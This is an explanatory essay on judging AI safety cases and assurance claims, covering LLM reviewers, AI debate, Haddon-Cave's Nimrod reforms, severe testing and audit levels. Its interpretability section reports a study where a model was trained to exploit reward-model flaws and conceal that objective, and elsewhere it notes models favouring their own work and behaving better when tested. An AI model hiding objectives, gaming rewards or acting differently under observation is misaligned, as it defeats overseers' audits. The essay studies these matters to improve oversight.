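A language model can read a safety case written in ordinary English, so it could catch mistakes that a proof checker would miss. It also doesn't get tired, which would help with long safety cases. *LLMs as Judges* notes that the safety case for an air traffic control system may be over 500 pages long and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar et al., 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, now a very old model, could produce the same doubts about safety claims as human analysts, who had listed 123. The claims came from two safety arguments, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams and one for a small drone's battery. The model received one claim at a time, with no other information about the system.

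| Result | Share of the analysts' doubts |
|---|---|
| Full match | More than half |
| Partial match | More than a third |
| No match | 17 of 123, or 14% |

The model also generated five reasonable doubts about the drone that the analysts had overlooked. One was that birds might attack the drone, forcing it to dodge and use more power.

These figures look far better than the one-third of defects that a single reader typically finds, but the tasks were different. The model could list any number of doubts, and some were redundant or far-fetched, such as problems with the budget. If a model lists ten doubts about each of 500 claims and an engineer spends ten minutes on each doubt, the review would take 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. A tired engineer might dismiss an important doubt along with the far-fetched ones.

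Gohar and Lutz also found that the model had difficulty challenging the assumptions behind a claim. One claim about the collider relied on monitoring a signal at a particular frequency. The analysts asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since the equipment might accept a similar one in its place, but the model's output did not raise this concern. This is a serious weakness because a reviewer would need to ask the same kind of question about the pump's ten-minute alarm.

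Newer models probably do better, though later research has not always measured how many flaws they miss. *LLMs as Judges*, for example, had four models review whole safety arguments and rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but a review can be clear and informative without mentioning the most important flaw. Some reviews contained invented details or were too general to be much use, so the researchers concluded that people still had to refine them.

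### Does debate help people judge?

A person who can't assess an AI's work directly might learn something by watching two AIs debate it. Each AI defends a different answer and attacks the other's, and a human judge decides which answer is right. Supporters hope that a false answer will be easier to attack than a true one, even if the judge could not have found the mistake alone.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether AI debates help people judge answers they cannot check themselves. Judges answered questions about stories they were not allowed to read, while the AI debaters had the full text. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help.

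*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied people who already had strong beliefs about Covid-19. Those who watched an AI debate were about 10% more accurate at judging factual claims than those who consulted a single AI adviser. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream beliefs than for sceptics.

These results are encouraging for disputes that a judge can settle from a text or published evidence. A second adviser gives the judge a reason to doubt the first, and people may not find such reasons on their own. In the experiment on confirmation bias described earlier, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident even in the wrong ones.

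Safety reviewers often lack a fact that isn't in any document. Two debaters could quote the pump's test log accurately without either knowing how long a nurse takes to reach the far beds. They might point out that this isn't in the log, and the reviewer could then go and time the nurses.

### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI to write code and documents, so the same model, or a similar one, may write a safety case and then review it. Suppose an AI reviewer passes 99% of sound safety cases and misses 20% of the fatal flaws in cases written by people. The likelihood ratio of a pass is about 5, like that of the strong review in the first section. But suppose the same model helped write the case and removed every flaw it recognised. The case is better, but the model can't detect most of the flaws that remain. If it misses 80% of them, the ratio falls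 to about 1.2, and a pass is only weak evidence that the case is sound.

The 80% is invented, but models do share mistakes. Ron and colleagues' coding agents failed together far more often than independent programs would have, even though the agents used models from several companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Using a reviewer from another company may therefore help less than it appears to.

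Models can also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models tended to rate their own summaries of news articles above summaries by other models or by people. When training made a model better at recognising its own writing, it favoured that writing more strongly. The experiments used older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and summarising news is different from arguing that a system is safe. But a company that asks a model to review a safety case the model wrote risks the same bias.

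AI reviewers can be useful despite these problems. If people check the concerns a model raises, even a biased model can help them find real flaws. The danger is in assuming that no flaws remain when the model finds none. Researchers can estimate how reliable that assumption is by planting flaws in a safety case and counting how many the model misses, although it may catch planted flaws more often than the kinds its own reasoning tends to produce.

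### Can reviewers look inside the model?

A model's hidden objective might never appear in a safety case or in the model's behaviour during tests, but interpretability researchers may find evidence of it by studying the model's internal workings.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, the model learned from documents that these programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it began adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The researchers also trained it not to admit its objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

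Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, probing the model's behaviour, and using a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label.

This is some of the best evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability. The researchers had planted the objective by training the model on documents that described it, so the teams could find those documents by searching. If a model developed an objective by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

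The experiment is also too small to show how much a reviewer should trust a team that finds no hidden objective. If each team with full access had only a 37% chance of finding the objective, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and such a team finds nothing. Assuming teams never raise false alarms, that chance falls to about 1.1% if they find 90% of hidden objectives, but only to about 6.5% if they find 37%. Researchers would need to repeat the exercise with many models, including some with no hidden objective, to learn which detection rate is closer to the truth.

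Explaining everything a model does is much harder. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes tools that follow some of the steps a model takes internally to produce an answer. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school. But the tools showed two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. Even on short prompts, the tools captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

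A tool that sees only part of the computation can still find problems. If it caught half of the dangerous plans that other checks miss, it would be well worth having, but a company couldn't use a clean result to show that a model has no such plans. Somebody also has to check the tool. That was easier with the Riemann proof, because mathematicians knew exactly what rules the kernel was supposed to enforce. Interpretability researchers can train a model to have a known objective and test whether a tool reveals it, but they would still have to show that the tool works on objectives nobody deliberately trained into the model.

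## What distinguishes real assurance from paper compliance?

A hospital that wants to buy an AI product usually can't look inside the model or repeat the developer's tests, so it has to judge a safety certificate by asking about the claim, the evidence and the people who reviewed them. An accident investigator, engineers, AI researchers and a philosopher have proposed criteria for this. Each set leaves out something that another includes, but together they suggest eight questions an outsider can ask.

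### What Haddon-Cave wanted to change

After investigating the Nimrod accident, Haddon-Cave listed twelve common faults in British military safety cases. Many of the cases were too long, partly because a thick report helped consultants justify their invoices. Authors wrote in obscure language and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Project teams routinely hired consultants who might never have visited the aircraft, and hardly consulted the crews and mechanics who knew it best. Some cases followed a format so mechanical that secretaries at the consulting firms had prepared them.

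He also objected that people writing safety cases set out to argue that an aircraft was safe, when they should have asked why a hazard might make it unsafe. To change this, he proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases". They would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". By "home-grown" he meant that the armed forces should write them and give front-line crews and mechanics a major role.

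He recommended an article by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about mistakes people make when writing safety cases. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write when the design is already final and would cost too much to change, so they can only explain problems away. Kelly also warned that a large coloured diagram can make readers more confident in its argument than they should be.

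The defence ministry accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, a decision he welcomed in a public statement, *Nimrod Review* (2009). The new name was one of the four it rejected. According to the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the ministry argued that "name changes will add confusion" and that it could achieve the same aim without one.

That view is reasonable, but the recommendations the ministry accepted had mixed results. By 2012, the panel had marked the demand for a single, concise safety case for each type of aircraft as completed because the regulations now required one. It had not examined in detail whether safety cases had become shorter, but it did find that front-line staff were increasingly involved in them.

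Some years later, the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator created on Haddon-Cave's recommendation, admitted in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that safety cases were "all too often" just stores of evidence, with nothing connecting the evidence to the claim. The manual reprints his list of faults. This suggests that people can agree with a list of faults and still commit them, though it doesn't prove that the reforms failed, because nobody has compared safety cases from before and after them.

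### Looking for reasons the claim is wrong

A short, readable safety case can still rest on bad evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed stricter rules for evidence and reasoning. If a developer reports that a system "passed 1,000 tests" but doesn't count failures, the claim is weak because almost any system will eventually pass that many. The developer should instead claim that the system passed 1,000 tests in a row, with no failures in any other tests, which an unreliable system would be unlikely to do.

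To judge how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one, they suggest a measure devised by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. For the two reviews in the first section, a pass scores 0.02 from the weak review and 0.66 from the strong one.

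Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements, such as "low" or "high", to numbers, and even a rough judgement can expose a problem. In one of their examples, engineers had checked the program that marks test results by using it on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have since changed, that check provides no information about the new ones. AI developers who rely on tests of an earlier model have the same problem.

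They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. For the drug pump, the engineers would have to add a claim that they had considered every way a flat battery could interrupt the drug, and then find evidence for it. When authors can't complete a step, they insert a claim that something is missing and leave it unsupported, so that readers can see the gap.

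An argument with many necessary claims needs very good evidence for each. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent claims and assessors are 95% confident in each, they can be only 36% confident that all 20 are true.

The most distinctive part of the method is the counter-case, in which people argue that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving this job to a separate team, because it may raise doubts that the authors would never think of. The team succeeds if it finds a single serious flaw that the authors haven't dealt with. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby called counter-cases a new idea that still needed evaluation. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case have since written three, and BlackBerry QNX's engineers had already found more than twenty problems with a similar method. These examples are encouraging, but neither included a comparison with an ordinary review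 of the same system.

The search for doubts can stop when people have dealt with every doubt they know of and believe that no other credible doubt would change the conclusion. They may leave a doubt unresolved if they have examined and accepted it. This rule is hard to enforce because a team that barely looked for problems may sincerely believe that none remain.

### Would a false claim have failed?

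The philosopher Deborah Mayo has proposed a more exact way to judge how thoroughly someone looked for problems. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains that a claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. Volkswagen's laboratory tests did not meet this standard, because a cheating car would also have passed, but the road tests came much closer.

*Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) quotes two versions of Mayo's principle. In the weak version, results that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically incapable of finding flaws. In the strong version, they are good evidence if the method was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none. An outsider can often apply the weak version without statistics. For example, GS Yuasa's scanner couldn't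 show the defects it was meant to find, so a clean scan was very weak evidence that there were none.

The same result can be strong evidence for one claim and almost no evidence for another. Suppose an AI model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a random sample from a large collection.

| Claim about the whole collection | Chance that the test would have exposed a model just over the limit |
|---|---|
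| It helps with fewer than 1 in 100 requests | 95% |
| It helps with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests | 26% |

A developer who makes the second claim is relying on a test that would usually miss the problem.

Mayo judges the whole testing procedure as well as its final result. The Deepwater Horizon crew kept testing until they got a good reading, a procedure that would also have passed many bad seals. A certificate that mentions only the last test therefore leaves out the earlier tests, which a reader needs to know about.

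*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) objects that Mayo provides no general way to calculate how probable a result is if the claim is false. A claim can be false in many ways. An unsafe pump might fail every tenth time, or only on the night shift, and a test that is severe for the first fault may be useless for the second. Reviewers therefore have to name the particular fault a test would expose. No behavioural test is severe for an objective that a model conceals perfectly.

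Mayo accepts that researchers can test small claims one at a time and use the results to help decide on a larger theory. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) reports the criticism that a theory is always less likely to pass all of these tests than to pass any one of them. Safety cases have the same weakness, as the example with 20 claims shows. This is a good reason to test the complete system as well as its parts.

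Some researchers have begun to apply the idea to AI. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test that an algorithm will probably fail if it doesn't predict what its makers say it predicts. For example, an algorithm meant to predict who will fall ill might instead predict who visits the doctor often.

### How much does the reader have to trust?

Readers who never see the evidence also need to know how much of it the reviewers checked for themselves. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are useful because each includes a list of what the auditors assume.

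| Level | Time | What auditors might find | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Most of what the company told the auditors |
| 2, moderate | Months | Careless work; favourable results picked from a larger set | That the parts examined were typical and nobody was deceiving the auditors |
| 3, high | Years | Most concealment; large training runs that the company hid | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
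| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate, well-funded deception | That the computer chips and cryptographic tools are sound |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, they thought the third was at least very difficult and the fourth infeasible. The middle columns show what they expect, but nobody has measured how many unsafe systems would pass at each level.

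They also explain how an accurate audit can mislead. Auditors may examine a company's best-behaved product while the company uses a riskier model internally. They may test a model before somebody gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Combining parts that are each safe may create a dangerous system. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model itself easy to steal, and a thief could run it without safeguards.

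An audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors might examine a company's management once or twice a year, review each major release, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Researchers have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

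Haddon-Cave wanted fewer documents and more of the work done in-house, while Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to see far more. Both aims can be met if the people who build and use a system write a short argument and outsiders can examine all the records behind it.

### Eight questions for an outsider

| Question | Why it matters | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim specific enough to be false? | Nobody can test "safe" without a harm, a rate and conditions of use | No accident would contradict it |
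| Would the evidence look different if the claim were false? | If not, it is worthless in any quantity | The file lists passes, but not the faults that each test would expose |
| Could the reviewer see what mattered? | The danger may be in a record or product that nobody showed them | The company chose every document |
| Did the reviewer have the skill and time? | People miss flaws in long files and unfamiliar systems | One week for 5,000 pages, and nobody who has used the product |
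| Who paid, and who could suppress the result? | Reviewers may want the next contract, and readers never learn of a buried report | The terms are secret |
| Did anyone argue the opposite case? | People who expect a system to be safe may not look for reasons to doubt it | The authors raised only doubts they could easily answer |
| Could the review have stopped the release? | After a launch, a serious flaw is expensive to admit | The review came after the launch |
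| When does the conclusion expire? | Products and their uses change | No version number or end date |

The evidence behind these questions varies in strength. Some of the strongest is on payment, from the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat. The evidence on time comes mainly from 26 software developers who found more defects in shorter documents. The evidence on counter-cases and the power to stop a release consists only of individual cases and general reasoning.

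A certificate gives no real assurance if the evidence would look the same whether the claim was true or false, even if the other seven answers are good. Some questions matter less when anyone can repeat the check. For example, anyone can run a proof written in Lean through a checking program, so it hardly matters who wrote the proof or paid for it. Outsiders can't repeat the check for most safety claims, which is part of what Seth and Sankarapu mean by fragile assurance, so they need to know who did the checking and on what terms.

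### Two certificates for one product

Suppose a developer sells an AI system that reads patients' messages to their clinic and marks each one "urgent" or "routine". Two groups of reviewers certify it.

| | Thick certificate, 240 pages | Short certificate, 4 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The system is "safe and effective for clinical use" | For adult patients, version 3.1 marks fewer than 1 in 100 urgent messages as routine and fewer than 1 in 10 routine messages as urgent |
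| Evidence | It marked 99.6% of 50,000 messages correctly | It missed 1 of 600 urgent messages and raised 140 false alarms in 2,000 routine ones |
| What reviewers saw | Documents chosen by the developer | The version on sale, its error records and two working clinics |
| Skill and time | Two auditors for a week | Two doctors and an engineer for six weeks |
| Payment and publication | The developer paid and could block the report | A health authority paid, and the reviewers could publish |
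| Opposite case | None | Three nurses looked for dangerous mistakes |
| Power to stop release | None; the auditors signed a month after the launch | The launch waited five weeks for a correction |
| Expiry | None | After six months, or when the model changes |

Only 200 of the 50,000 messages were urgent, so a program that marked every message "routine" would get the other 49,800 right and score 99.6%, the same as the system. The thick certificate's main evidence would therefore look the same if the system missed every emergency, and another 240 pages about the developer's management procedures wouldn't change that.

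The 600 urgent messages are a much more severe test. If the system missed 1 in 100, it would have only about a 2% chance of missing at most one of them. The developer originally claimed only that the system rarely missed urgent messages. The nurses pointed out that a program could satisfy this claim by marking everything "urgent", and that staff would soon ignore it. The developer then added the limit on false alarms. The nurses also found that the system often misunderstood parents writing about their children, so the short certificate covers only adults and the clinics send children's messages to a person.

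The product is equally safe with either certificate, but a clinic with only the thick one wouldn't know to keep children's messages away from the system.

The short certificate has weaknesses too. Doctors had recognised all 600 messages as urgent, so the sample leaves out emergencies that doctors also overlooked. The claim is also fairly modest, because clinics that receive 20,000 urgent messages a year could have almost 200 missed without contradicting it. The clinics still have to decide whether that is acceptable, perhaps by finding out how many messages their receptionists miss.

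### Won't this become another checklist?

A developer who knows the eight questions can prepare for them. It can commission a weak counter-case, set an expiry date that it renews automatically, and hire a doctor who signs without reading. Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of problem and cite Goodhart's law, which they describe as the tendency of people who have to meet a measure to pursue it instead of the result it stands for. The British military manual shows how easily this could happen. It warns against the "tick-box exercise" that the Nimrod safety case became, then provides its own tables of required conditions and questions to answer.

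Brundage and colleagues suggest setting general goals, updating the detailed methods as AI changes, and creating a body to inspect the auditors. They also propose measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This comparison would expose careless work, but not mistakes that all the auditors share.

A better reply to the objection is to test the reviewers on flaws that somebody has planted. Suppose an inspector hides 20 flaws in a safety case and the reviewers find 14 of them, along with 21 real flaws. They found 70% of the planted flaws. If they also found 70% of the real ones, the total number of real flaws is:

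21 ÷ (14/20) = 30

About 9 real flaws therefore remain. This is the capture-recapture method described earlier, with the inspector's list in place of a second reviewer's. A developer would find it hard to satisfy this check with paperwork, because the reviewers don't know where the planted flaws are.

The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted flaws, reviewers who found 14 might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which would put the number of real flaws between about 24 and 46. The planted flaws may also be easier to find than the real ones. If the reviewers had only a 35% chance of finding each real flaw, there would be about 60 real flaws, and 39 would remain undetected. An inspector can reduce this problem by copying flaws from past accidents and asking nurses, engineers and security experts to invent others, but the planted flaws still can't include kinds that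 nobody has thought of.

The method also counts a spelling mistake in a hazard log the same as a fatal design error. An inspector who cares mostly about fatal errors could give auditors complete files, each with one such error, and record how many they pass. This directly measures how often a review lets unsafe systems through, but it takes many files, because an auditor who rejects ten out of ten might still pass as many as a quarter of similar ones.

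Reviewers may work harder when they suspect a test, much as some AI models behave better, so inspectors should mix the planted files with ordinary work. Inspectors also need a reliable list of what they planted, because a false statement left in a real safety case could hurt someone. The method doesn't show whether anyone will act on what reviewers find, but inspectors could check that by tracking some of the real flaws to see whether anyone fixes them.

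### When weaker assurance is enough

Strict criteria are expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Delay also does harm if patients are waiting for a product that works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that excessive caution can lead people to add unnecessary evidence "just in case" and even to reject good systems. Haddon-Cave similarly complained about safety cases that cost far more than the risks they addressed could justify.

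Suppose a $1 million review reduces the chance that a product is dangerous from 10% to 2%. If a dangerous product would cause $100,000 of harm, the review prevents $8,000 of harm on average, far less than it costs. It becomes worthwhile when the possible harm exceeds $12.5 million. Even then, the developer may decline to pay for it, because the harm would fall on other people.

The harm from a wrong decision also depends on how soon somebody would notice it and whether they could undo the damage. A faulty program for sorting holiday photographs annoys its users until the next update, but nobody can recall a stolen model or instructions for making a pathogen. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a simplified method for everyday devices such as home fridges, but want much more rigour for critical systems. They add that minor risks may become intolerable when a product repeats them on a very large scale.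 A mistake that costs each of 50 million users one dollar does $50 million of damage.

A developer with a limited budget can often make a weaker claim instead of a strong one that its evidence doesn't support. In an example from *Assurance 2.0*, assessors who are 90% confident that a system meets a demanding safety level may, with some further analysis, be 99% confident that it exceeds the level below. The developer of the system that sorts patients' messages could test it on 100 urgent messages instead of 600 and claim only that it misses fewer than 1 in 20. A clinic might accept this if a nurse also reads every message by the end of the day.

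Weaker assurance differs from paper compliance as long as the certificate makes the weakness clear. Auditors working at Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. If the company's advertising shortens this to "independently audited", customers will assume the auditors checked much more than they did.
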